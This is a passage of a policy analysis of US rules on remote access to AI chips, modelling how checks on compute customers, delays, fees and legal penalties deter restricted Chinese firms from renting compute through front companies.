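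The study may overstate how many providers would have set up a company without identification, since some that didn't mention documents in their first e-mail might have asked for them before taking payment. The researchers also never submitted forged documents, and some of the firms that asked for identification would presumably have accepted a good forgery. The comparison with compute providers is limited too, because setting up a company is a cheap service in which clients pay partly for discretion, whereas a firm renting out $35 million of compute has its own reasons to find out whether the customer can pay.

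The experiment also applies more directly to compute, because an evader would approach a provider through a shell company. The provider in Malaysia may check the Singapore firm's registration carefully and find it in order, because the failure happened earlier, when someone created the firm without recording its owner.

### Rented compute that no check was meant to stop

Most reports of Chinese institutions using American chips remotely do not describe failed checks. Reuters reported the best-known case in 2024, after finding it in Chinese procurement documents. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, both barred from sale to China, on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary. In all, Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, four of which named Amazon as the provider.

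At $5 per chip-hour, the $28,000 pays for eight H100s for about a month, far below any threshold that researchers or governments have proposed for AI training. No rule barred such renting or obliged Amazon to verify its customers, so this was not a failed check, although *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), by a fellow of the Center for a New American Security in *Issues in Science and Technology*, treats the case as proof of a gap that Chinese entities have exploited. Journalists brought the case to light, which shows how little the government could see.

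The same caution applies to a much larger number. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to overseas data centres would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, and 31 percent by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which retells a Deutsche Welle report, adds that about three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article based on reporting in the South China Morning Post, gives the institute's estimate that rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, and China's total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million.

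Before November 2026, much of the renting of this capacity by Chinese companies was permitted or at least legally unsettled. UA.News, which writes that some Chinese companies rent it legally, is therefore more accurate than the Russian headline, which means "China gets around US sanctions through clouds". Providers often knew who their customers were. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which it describes as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Perfect KYC would not have changed this arrangement, and some of it may stay lawful under the exemption for recommender systems.

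The 24 percent measures dependence on rented compute, or roughly how much the US government could take away if every provider refused every restricted customer. It does not measure how many customers have deceived their providers. The figure is also an uncertain measure of dependence, since ChinaTalk's own model put the share at more than a third in April 2026 and at roughly a fifth in November.

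The total surely includes some evasion. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, which is unresolved. ChinaTalk sees the case as a sign that Chinese firms already get capacity through harmless-looking intermediaries.

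The failure rate would be the number of restricted customers who got more than the permitted amount of compute without a licence, divided by the number who tried. It is hard to measure because investigators would have to know about the customers who succeeded. The count should also not start before the February 2027 deadline, because until then a data centre with a long-standing Chinese customer may still be waiting for its licence.

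### Stolen and forged identities

The industry's main objection is that serious offenders will pass the checks under someone else's name. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, raised this objection in response to the Commerce Department's proposal for identity checks on foreign customers. It cited the presidential advisory committee NSTAC, which expected that "the identity-fraud market would expand to meet attackers' demand" for accounts that looked legitimate. The coalition added that offenders might take over the accounts of honest customers. Those accounts have already passed the checks at opening, so stricter checks on new customers would not prevent this.

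The coalition also argued that the government had no evidence that identity checks would reduce abuse. This is a fair complaint about the proposal, but it also weakens the committee's forecast because, by the coalition's own account, nobody had briefed the committee on any rigorous study of the trade-offs.

Forgery has since become easier, which strengthens the objection. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Arnold (2026) studied how North Korea and Iran use AI to evade sanctions. He finds that generative AI can produce convincing driving licences and bank statements in large numbers and help run networks of shell companies in several countries at once. Evaders can also build synthetic identities, which mix real people's stolen data with invented details. Arnold does not think AI has changed the basic methods, but he worries that checks relying largely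 on people reading documents may not keep up with the scale of evasion.

Cheap forgery lets an evader make more attempts and makes them harder to link to one another. If each new front has a 20 percent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent with five fronts and 99 percent with twenty. The provider may also refuse a smaller share of them as the forged documents improve.

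The main reply to this objection is that evasion gets harder as the order grows. A hacker who needs one rented server for a weekend can use a stolen name and card, so the objection probably holds for him. Someone who wants 800 H100s for a year needs a company that can pay $35 million and explain to a sales team why it wants them. Forged documents help with the company's paperwork, but they do not supply the money or a credible line of business. Heim and Egan expect evasion because banks have long experienced it, and they would have providers ask customers to identify a company's key personnel as well as its beneficial owners.

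Arnold draws the opposite conclusion from the industry's. He recommends KYC checks for compute and liability standards for cloud companies, and wants businesses to look at customers' behaviour as well as their documents. For a compute provider, that could mean noticing that the bookkeeping firm's 800 chips run at full capacity day and night, or that its administrators log in from a place where it has no office.

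The coalition's comments support this reply in one respect. The coalition argues that rented servers are less dangerous than a cheap second-hand computer because the provider controls the machines and can build systems to detect and prevent abuse. The provider keeps that control after a customer passes the first check with a false identity, so it has further chances to find the forbidden customer and close the account, though by then the customer will have used some of the compute.

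## Raising the cost of access and delaying it

A forbidden customer who gets past the checks still gets worse terms than an honest one. The Shenzhen company must pay whoever runs its front in Singapore, it probably pays more for each chip, and it starts later. The decision rule represents these disadvantages as an extra cost C and a delay t, which the example set at 10 units and half a year. Some of the cost and delay shrinks with practice, while the rest lasts as long as the company rents.

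### What evasion costs

On top of the roughly $35 million a year that any customer would pay for the 800 chips, an evader pays in other ways:

| Cost | Where it comes from | How it changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Finding a helper and getting the front through the checks | One-off, and shorter the second time |
| Intermediary's fee | The helper's work and legal risk | Partly one-off, mostly recurring |
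| Worse price | A customer in hiding cannot easily shop around or bargain | Recurring |
| Smaller or interrupted capacity | Staying below a threshold, or moving after a provider closes the account | Recurring |
| Management time | Keeping up the pretence with the provider | Heavy at first, then light |
| Risk of sudden cut-off | The provider may discover the owner at any time | Recurring while the account is open |

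Giving a customer less capacity often delays its work. If the company gets 400 chips instead of 800, a job that should take six months takes a year. How much this hinders the company depends on the job. Egan and Heim recall that when US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, people began spreading larger sums over several days or accounts, presumably at little expense beyond extra trips to the bank. Splitting a large training run over several data centres costs a developer much more, but serving a finished model from several costs little.

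The risk of a cut-off hinders a company even if no provider ever closes its account, because a careful company will keep a second provider in reserve and avoid jobs it cannot risk losing. A closure does more harm the longer the company takes to find a replacement. If a provider has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering the owner and closing the account, an account lasts ten months on average. A company that needs one month to find a new provider is then without chips for one month in eleven, or 9 percent of the time. One that needs three months is without them 23 percent of the time.

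One-off costs deter a company with a single project much better than one with several. Suppose 6 of the 10 units of extra cost go on setting up the front and only 4 recur, and the second project is delayed by three months instead of six. With the other values as before, the first project brings in 31.9 and costs 40, a loss of 8.1. Each later project brings in 40.5 and costs 34, a profit of 6.5. A company planning two projects would still obey the rule, since evading it would lose 1.6 overall, but one planning three would evade it and gain 4.8. This slightly overstates the benefit of evading, because it assumes that a company identified during its first project can carry on with the others.

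Providers can turn some one-off costs into recurring ones by repeating their checks. A front company that has to prove its ownership and explain its usage every year needs people to run it every year. Recurring costs are also the biggest difference between renting and smuggling, because someone who buys a smuggled chip pays the smuggler once and then owns it, while someone who rents under a false identity has to keep up the pretence until the work is done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking single shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time.

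### How long a delay has to be

Delay can make evasion pointless without any fee or legal risk. If the company is sure to get access and nothing else costs it anything, evasion pays as long as V·e^(−rt) is greater than U. Solving for t gives the delay at which the two are equal:

t = ln(V/U) / r

In the example V is 100, U is 50 and r is 0.4, so t is ln 2 / 0.4 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months. By then, the value of access has fallen from 100 to 50, which the company could have had from its lawful alternative on the first day.

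The rate r is in the denominator, so if access loses its value twice as fast, half the delay is enough:

| Yearly decay rate r | Value lost in a six-month delay | Delay that alone makes evasion pointless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 83 months |
| 0.2 | 10% | 42 months |
| 0.4 | 18% | 21 months |
| 0.8 | 33% | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 46% | 7 months |

The right r depends on what the company wants the chips for. It may be high for a developer competing to build the best model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own advanced AI, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. After waiting a year, a developer with a fixed budget could therefore afford a run 29 percent as large relative to the frontier. If the value of access falls in the same proportion, r is ln 3.5, or about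 1.25, and a delay of seven months is enough. This value of r is probably near the upper end, because a model some way behind the frontier can still earn money.

By contrast, a hacker may want a model good enough to find weaknesses in a particular power grid. The grid may not change much in a year, so r might be 0.1 or lower, and he would still find access worthwhile after several years. Delay therefore works best against companies in a race and worst against people who want to do a specific kind of harm. Against the second group, it helps mainly by giving others time to prepare.

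### Why the delay wears off

Compute and algorithms improve while the checks stay the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American think tank RAND, models what this does to controls on dangerous AI capabilities. Each actor in the model weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. After a developer demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms need less compute and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. Governments are willing to tolerate access for only some of them, so they have to keep out a growing number, and they may eventually be unable to sustain the work.

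An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to acquire, and ten forbidden actors would pay that price. The cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of forbidden actors who would pay. Enforcement costs $1 million a year for each of these actors, and the government can spend at most $100 million a year.

| What changes | Years until enforcement costs exceed the budget |
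|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 |
| Checks add 20% to the cost of access | 3.6 |
| Checks double the cost of access | 4.3 |
| Checks quadruple the cost of access | 5.3 |
| Enforcement costs grow only with the square root of the number of actors | 6.6 |

Doubling the cost of access delays an actor by one year, because the cost of the technology halves in that time. A surcharge of 20 percent, which might be what an intermediary charges, adds a delay of about three months. Cheaper enforcement can delay access for much longer, which fits Sytsma's advice to invest in methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Comparing customers' names with a government list is one such method, since checking one more name costs almost nothing, but tracing beneficial owners through foreign company registers takes staff time for every customer.

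Sytsma finds that such controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. His conditions may differ from those in the invented example, where controls fail only if the cost of access keeps falling, enforcement costs rise with the number of actors, and the budget does not keep up. Governments can influence the second and third of these but can do little about the first. Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently, even if nobody weakens the policy.

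The remote-access rule has the same weakness because its threshold is a fixed computing speed. As chips improve, smaller and cheaper orders will cross the threshold, so data centres will have to examine more customers unless BIS raises it, which would let restricted companies lawfully get more compute.

Sytsma also points out that higher costs change the decisions only of actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price. People who lose one kind of access may also move to another. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users choosing between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot, and examines when changing the channels' relative cost steers users as intended, has little effect or backfires. A check that makes well-run cloud providers expensive for everyone could backfire by sending customers to providers that keep no records. This is less likely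 if the check adds almost no cost for honest customers.

One alternative to renting many chips is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures that make distillation more expensive, or make the resulting models worse, are unlikely to change the incentives to do it. Distillation might give the Shenzhen company a good model with fewer rented chips, in which case the checks would delay the company less than you would expect from the number of chips.

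Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that people will get around any single point of control, so it recommends several layers, including compute thresholds, limits on who can run what queries on finished models, and verification of those who use frontier systems through the cloud. Under the decision rule, these layers can work even if an evader can pass each one, because it has to bear the combined cost of passing them all.

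### What defenders do with the time

The value of a delay to the rest of the world depends on what happens during it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also obstructs beneficial uses. They want governments to put more effort into adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has already spread to a given extent.

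In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Against AI-assisted hacking, they could help power and water companies rework their security and build the newest models into defensive software. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these examples only as a sketch.

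Toner's argument depends on the difference between tracking the frontier and controlling a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government that wants to track the frontier can concentrate on a few very large projects. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class cluster to run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. In her view, controls on chips are useless against someone with eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic against someone assembling hundreds of thousands. The 800 chips in the running example fall between these cases, so customer checks would presumably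 be of intermediate use.

Toner disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and similar actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding trained models against theft and building safeguards into them. She would use some of the same tools, but only to lengthen the buffer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports her on how much the stricter policy would demand. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

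The main doubt about buffers is whether they are long enough. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and many Chinese companies let anyone download their models. Six months is enough to patch software but probably not to develop a vaccine or retrain the staff of every water company. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, that a new technique might suddenly make already widely available models better at hacking, and that several threats might arrive at once. She still thinks using the buffers well is a better aim than trying to deny access for good.

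The lead may also shrink without anyone noticing. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that is as far behind as before could catch up in less time if it broke the agreement. A government that wants to know how much delay its controls cause would have to measure the lead regularly, in months.

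A short delay by itself prevents little harm, according to a formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The paper compares publishing a model for anyone to download with giving only selected users access, but the arithmetic is similar for rented chips. Suppose an adversary gets the capability anyway at a rate λ, after an average wait of 1/λ years, and people discount future harm at a yearly rate ρ. Controlled access then leaves a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm the adversary would have caused with immediate access. With ρ at 10 percent, an average wait of five years avoids a third of the harm, while a wait of six and a half months avoids about 5 percent.

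These figures leave out what defenders do, and defenders can make a short delay worthwhile by reducing the harm that follows it. But in the same model, controlled access also makes defenders wait for the capability, and broad release becomes the better policy if the adversary gets the capability quickly enough. Customer checks on compute have a similar problem if a security company waits three weeks for chips it needs to find and fix software weaknesses. Ideally, the checks would take a day for such a company and months for a front company.

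### A supply shutdown that researchers measured

Nobody seems to have measured how long customer checks delay evaders in the compute market. The closest measured case comes from the market for illegal drugs. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of the ingredients for methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, followed what happened to the drug and its users:

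| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

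Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. They attribute the large effect to the small number of firms that distributed the ingredients. The fairly quick recovery suggests that producers found substitutes.

The drug's price recovered after four months, but the drug stayed weaker than before for more than a year, and hospital admissions stayed low for longer than the price stayed high. Price alone was therefore a misleading measure of the market's recovery. Similarly, the hourly price an evader pays for compute could return to normal while the evader still gets fewer chips, slower connections between them or frequent interruptions.

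The length of the disruption also matters in the running example. If the Shenzhen company loses access for four months, at an r of 0.4, the value of that access falls by 12 percent, and evasion is still well worth it if there are no other obstacles. An 18-month loss reduces the value by 45 percent. Evasion then gains the company only 4.9 more than the lawful alternative, so even a small fee would make it pointless.

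The market for rented chips is also concentrated, since three data centres in Johor hold most of the known overseas capacity with links to Chinese tenants. If their operators stopped serving restricted companies, those companies might have trouble replacing the capacity at first. The recovery could be slower than in 1995, because building a data centre takes longer than finding a new source of chemicals, and its owner needs export-controlled chips. It could be faster if data centres elsewhere have spare capacity and are willing to rent it.

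The comparison is weakest on how the control worked. The US government closed two suppliers, which affected all their customers at once, whereas customer checks leave suppliers in business and affect only the buyers who fail them. The disruption from checks would probably be smaller and the search for a substitute easier. Another difference is that methamphetamine users buy the drug repeatedly, and a delay does not make it worth less to them.

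Later state laws restricted over-the-counter medicines that people could use to make methamphetamine, which is somewhat closer to a check on buyers. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. This is a large effect on local producers, but it doesn't show how much less of the drug people could get, since they may get it from elsewhere. Similarly, fewer fronts applying to Malaysian providers would not prove that Chinese companies had less compute. Overall, more controls on drug ingredients have failed than worked, and the effects of those that worked have lasted between a few months and seven years.

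### The price of racks in China

A rack of Nvidia B300 chips reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. If those figures are accurate, Chinese buyers paid about 4.7 times as much as buyers elsewhere.

This sale is evidence about controls on chips. The US bans direct sales of B300s to China, so the buyer pays for scarcity and for the smugglers' risk. A company that rents the same chips in Malaysia would not pay this premium, because it never has to bring them into China. The sale also happened a month before the remote-access rule took effect, when few providers had a clear duty to turn Chinese customers away.

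The gap suggests that renting abroad was an imperfect substitute for owning chips at home. If the two had been equally good and available, few buyers would have paid an extra $2.2 million for a rack. It is unclear from the price whether buyers wanted chips that no foreign provider could switch off, were unable to send their data abroad, or could not find enough chips to rent.

A better measure of what the checks cost evaders would be how much more per hour a restricted company pays through an intermediary than an ordinary customer pays for the same chips in the same data centre. No one appears to have published such figures, and evaders have good reason to keep them private. Even a rise in that difference would be hard to attribute to the checks, because Nvidia has also been limiting supply. Over the summer it began to require foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue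 outside China if they want new agreements, and this year it has cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half. Both steps could raise rental prices for Chinese companies, including those that rent openly under their own names.

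## Deterring evasion through legal risk

A company that can pay an intermediary and wait six months for its chips may still obey the rule because it fears punishment. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. In the decision rule, the expected punishment is pS, where p is the chance of identification and S is the evader's loss.

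With no extra cost or delay, legal risk deters the Shenzhen company only if p is at least one third. If investigators identified only one evader in five, S would have to be 250 instead of 150 to deter the company.

### Certainty and severity

Doubling the chance of identification (p) and doubling the penalty (S) have the same effect in the formula, but real offenders seem to respond more to the first. Becker noted that people with court experience commonly held this view. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more consistently than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening prison sentences that are already long adds little deterrence. Penalties are easier to raise, however, because Congress can double a maximum fine by changing one number, while doubling the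 chance of identification takes more investigators, better records and help from foreign governments.

One likely reason is that people give less weight to losses in the distant future. Someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year regards a 20-year prison sentence as only 37 percent worse than a 10-year one, whereas doubling the chance of the 10-year sentence doubles the expected loss. Raising a fine also stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the offender owns. A front company with $1 million in assets would lose the same amount to a $70 million fine as to a $1 million one.

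Threats of punishment also fail to deter people who don't expect to be caught. That may be why mentioning the penalties made no difference in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's experiment with firms that set up companies.

Most of Nagin's evidence concerns policing, prisons and ordinary crime. A company that pays export lawyers knows the penalties and probably plans further ahead than a burglar, so severe penalties may deter it more. Nobody seems to have done a comparable review for export offences.

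### Who has something to lose

The Shenzhen company, its helper in Singapore and the provider in Malaysia may all take part in the same evasion but face very different legal risks. If evasion has no other drawbacks, each is deterred when the chance of identification exceeds its gain from evasion divided by its loss if identified. The figures below are invented. The first three rows use the units of the running example, and the last is in millions of dollars.

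| Party | Gain from evasion | Loss if identified | Chance of identification that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen company that also depends on American parts and software | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| Chinese military laboratory already on the Entity List | 50 | 10 | Not even 100% is enough |
| Helper in Singapore | 10 | 150 | 7% |
| Provider in Malaysia that needs more American chips | 7 | 100 | 7% |

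American courts can rarely punish a user in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but the US government can put the user on the Entity List. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that BIS may list foreign parties that train AI models for certain military uses on behalf of Chinese companies, even if nobody has broken an export rule. In the remote-access rule, BIS also threatens foreign persons involved in evasion with listing and temporary export bans. These penalties would hurt a phone maker that needs American parts, but they would do little further harm to a laboratory already on the list.

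The helper in Singapore has more to fear, since it has assets there and Singapore does have an extradition treaty with the United States. This can also deter a user that doesn't fear legal action, because the helper will charge for the risk it takes. If the helper faces a one-in-five chance of losing 150, it should ask for a fee of at least 30. A user that gains 50 would pay this and go ahead. A half-year delay reduces the user's gain to 31.9, so after the fee, any other cost above 1.9 would make the evasion unprofitable.

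The user can look for a cheaper helper. Someone who would lose only 20 might ask for a fee of 4. But a person with so little to lose would have trouble persuading a provider that he has $35 million to spend on chips.

Suppose the $35 million contract would bring the provider a profit of $7 million, and the provider expects to earn $100 million from chips it has yet to buy. If being identified would prevent it from buying those chips, any chance of identification above 7 percent makes its expected loss larger than that profit. The threat is weaker for a provider that already owns all the chips it wants, or whose owners plan to close the business in two years.

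### How sellers and providers become liable

BIS can punish a chip seller under the new data-centre control only if the seller had "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The seller's risk of punishment is therefore the chance that BIS discovers the use multiplied by the chance that it can then prove knowledge. The export regulations let BIS infer knowledge from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts, but proving that the avoidance was deliberate may take internal e-mails or a witness.

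The remote-access rule makes it much easier to prove a seller's knowledge, because a data centre's failure to explain its customer checks now "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). Suppose BIS discovers 30 percent of violations and could previously prove the seller's knowledge in a third of those cases, giving the seller a 10 percent chance of punishment. If the presumption now establishes knowledge in nine cases in ten, that chance rises to 27 percent without BIS hiring more investigators.

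A provider that checked the Singapore firm carefully and was still deceived probably lacked knowledge. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to check carefully even if the checks sometimes fail. The presumption probably matters most for civil fines, because a criminal conviction requires proof of a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt.

According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. Buying servers made outside the United States does not avoid the requirement if they contain Nvidia chips. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, companies that know of a restricted use can no longer rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts. BIS may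 also notify a company in writing that particular exports need a licence, after which the company would find it hard to claim it did not know.

Companies that broke BIS's 2023 control, as BIS now interprets it, "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", in wording quoted by Holland & Knight. BIS's penalty guidelines generally halve the starting figure for a fine when a company reports itself.

This discount raises the chance of identification because several companies usually know about the same arrangement. If the seller, the data centre and the helper each have an independent 15 percent chance of reporting themselves, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will, which is more than the one third needed to deter the Shenzhen company. Each also has a reason to report before the others do.

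### Fines, prison terms and lost supplies

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, BIS can impose a fixed amount for each violation ($374,474 in 2025, after inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from dealing in American exports.

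A fine of twice the rent for 800 H100s for a year would be about $70 million. BIS might use the price of the chips instead, since it regards the violation as a transfer of hardware. Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. In January 2026, BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate admitted to causing illegal transfers worth about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. That was about a quarter of the maximum fine, which was twice the value of the transfers.

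At the same ratio, the Malaysian provider would be fined about $19 million over a contract that earns it $7 million, so the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 37 percent. With the maximum fine of $70 million, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Losing $100 million in future profits would deter it at 7 percent, and a chip seller can cause that loss by refusing to sell to it, without going to court or proving anything.

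### What Nvidia and its sellers did in 2026

Suppliers seem to have started refusing. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources in CNBC, the Financial Times and The Information, and from articles that retell those reports. TechRadar covers the Financial Times' account of Nvidia's revenue condition. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* retells CNBC's reports, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* retells the later ones. (Neoclouds are compute providers that specialise in renting out AI chips.) *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) retells reports from The Information and the Financial Times and is the weakest of these sources.

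| Reported step in 2026 | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Summer: Nvidia requires foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of revenue outside China | Financial Times, unnamed sources; Nvidia staff gave the condition verbally, for future deals only | General statement from Nvidia that does not address the condition |
| Months before mid-November: Nvidia warns buyers that a bill on remote access could expose them to legal action | CNBC, unnamed sources | None reported |
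| By mid-November: Nvidia will not sell to firms that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies | CNBC, which attributes the limit to Nvidia | None reported |
| After November 16: chip sellers refuse neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies | CNBC, two unnamed sources | Nvidia and BIS did not immediately reply |
| By November 30: Nvidia demands neoclouds' customer lists before allocating chips | The Information | Nvidia declined to comment |
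| By November 30: Nvidia tells manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia for now | Financial Times | None reported |

It is unclear whether the 51 percent condition and the 50 percent limit are two policies or two accounts of the same one. They are not equivalent, since a provider that rents 60 percent of its chips to Chinese companies at low prices could still earn most of its revenue elsewhere. There is better evidence that Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls, which both ABP Live and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* report. Tom's Hardware adds that companies must join Nvidia's chip-tracking system to remain official partners.

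If the reports are right, legal risk changed suppliers' behaviour before anybody had paid a penalty under the remote-access rule. Nvidia set its revenue condition months before the rule existed, and the sellers issued their refusals within ten days of its announcement. But other pressures affected suppliers too. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so refusing one buyer costs it little. It can also reportedly take back chips if a data centre falls behind schedule, a condition related more to scarcity than to export law. The Treasury Secretary had also demanded changes at the company amid allegations of spying.

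Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that thousands of B300 chips went up for resale after the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres were looking for American customers, and the rental price of a B300 had fallen by about 7 percent in a month. This is consistent with providers giving up Chinese tenants, but one month of prices is weak evidence, and investors had also begun to doubt whether the AI boom would last. Lower prices would also help an evader whose front company passes as an ordinary Singaporean customer.

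All these reports concern sellers and providers. None shows a Chinese user or an intermediary giving up a plan to evade the rule.

### Lawful customers turned away

The remote-access rule lets a data centre rent up to 222 B300s to a restricted company without a licence, but the sellers' reported condition allows none. A data centre that rents 50 B300s to a Chinese university would break no rule, but the sellers might refuse to supply it with more chips. The exemption for software that ranks products or videos would be of little use for the same reason. One Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that even Nvidia's milder revenue condition would "definitely hurt business" if strictly enforced.

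Banks have reacted to legal risk in a similar way, a practice known as de-risking. *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), a World Bank survey, found that about half of responding banking authorities had seen a decline in the accounts that banks in different countries hold with one another to make international payments. Among large international banks, 75 percent reported a decline. The US Government Accountability Office (2018) estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering, because such customers drew more attention from regulators. These figures do not measure how many lawful customers lost access because of legal risk alone, since some of the customers were surely criminals and banks also withdrew from foreign accounts because of low profits.

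A careful provider might turn away many honest customers because few applicants are fronts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are fronts, and the provider's checks flag nine of them along with 99 honest companies. Only 8.3 percent of the flagged applicants are fronts. If the provider refuses everyone flagged, it turns away 11 honest companies for each front.

Whether a provider refuses flagged applicants depends on how much it would lose if punished. If investigators identify one front in five, accepting a flagged applicant carries a 1.7 percent chance of punishment. A provider that would lose $200 million faces an expected loss of $3.3 million, less than the $7 million profit on the contract, so it accepts. A larger provider that would lose $500 million faces an expected loss of $8.3 million and refuses. This matches the World Bank's finding that large banks withdrew more often. Heavier penalties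 would make more providers refuse honest applicants, whereas better information about ownership would lead providers to flag fewer honest companies.

US officials may not mind if Chinese companies lose lawful access too, but that loss makes evasion more attractive. If the Shenzhen company can no longer rent even a few chips lawfully and the value of its alternative therefore falls from 50 to 40, the chance of identification needed to deter it rises from 33 to 40 percent.

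### Whether BIS has the authority

The threat also depends on whether courts would uphold the rule. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on rented computing capacity, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to extend its powers. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS now claims at least part of the power it had asked for. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

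BIS's best argument is that the rule controls hardware. Nobody disputes that BIS can require a licence to export a chip, and the 2018 act treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer that BIS can control. The argument is strongest for new chip sales and weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and is only accepting a new customer, since the chips stay where they are and do the same work for somebody else.

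BIS's reading of its 2023 control is even more doubtful, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable". Even if BIS wins this argument, later penalties could not have deterred companies from renting at the time, though they may make those companies more cautious about other unclear rules.

Doubt about whether the rule is lawful reduces the expected punishment. Suppose the Shenzhen company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court would throw out any penalty. Deterring it would then require a 44 percent chance of identification, up from 33 percent. A direct challenge to the rule would be difficult because the 2018 act largely exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency rules. But a defendant could still challenge BIS's authority if the government prosecuted.

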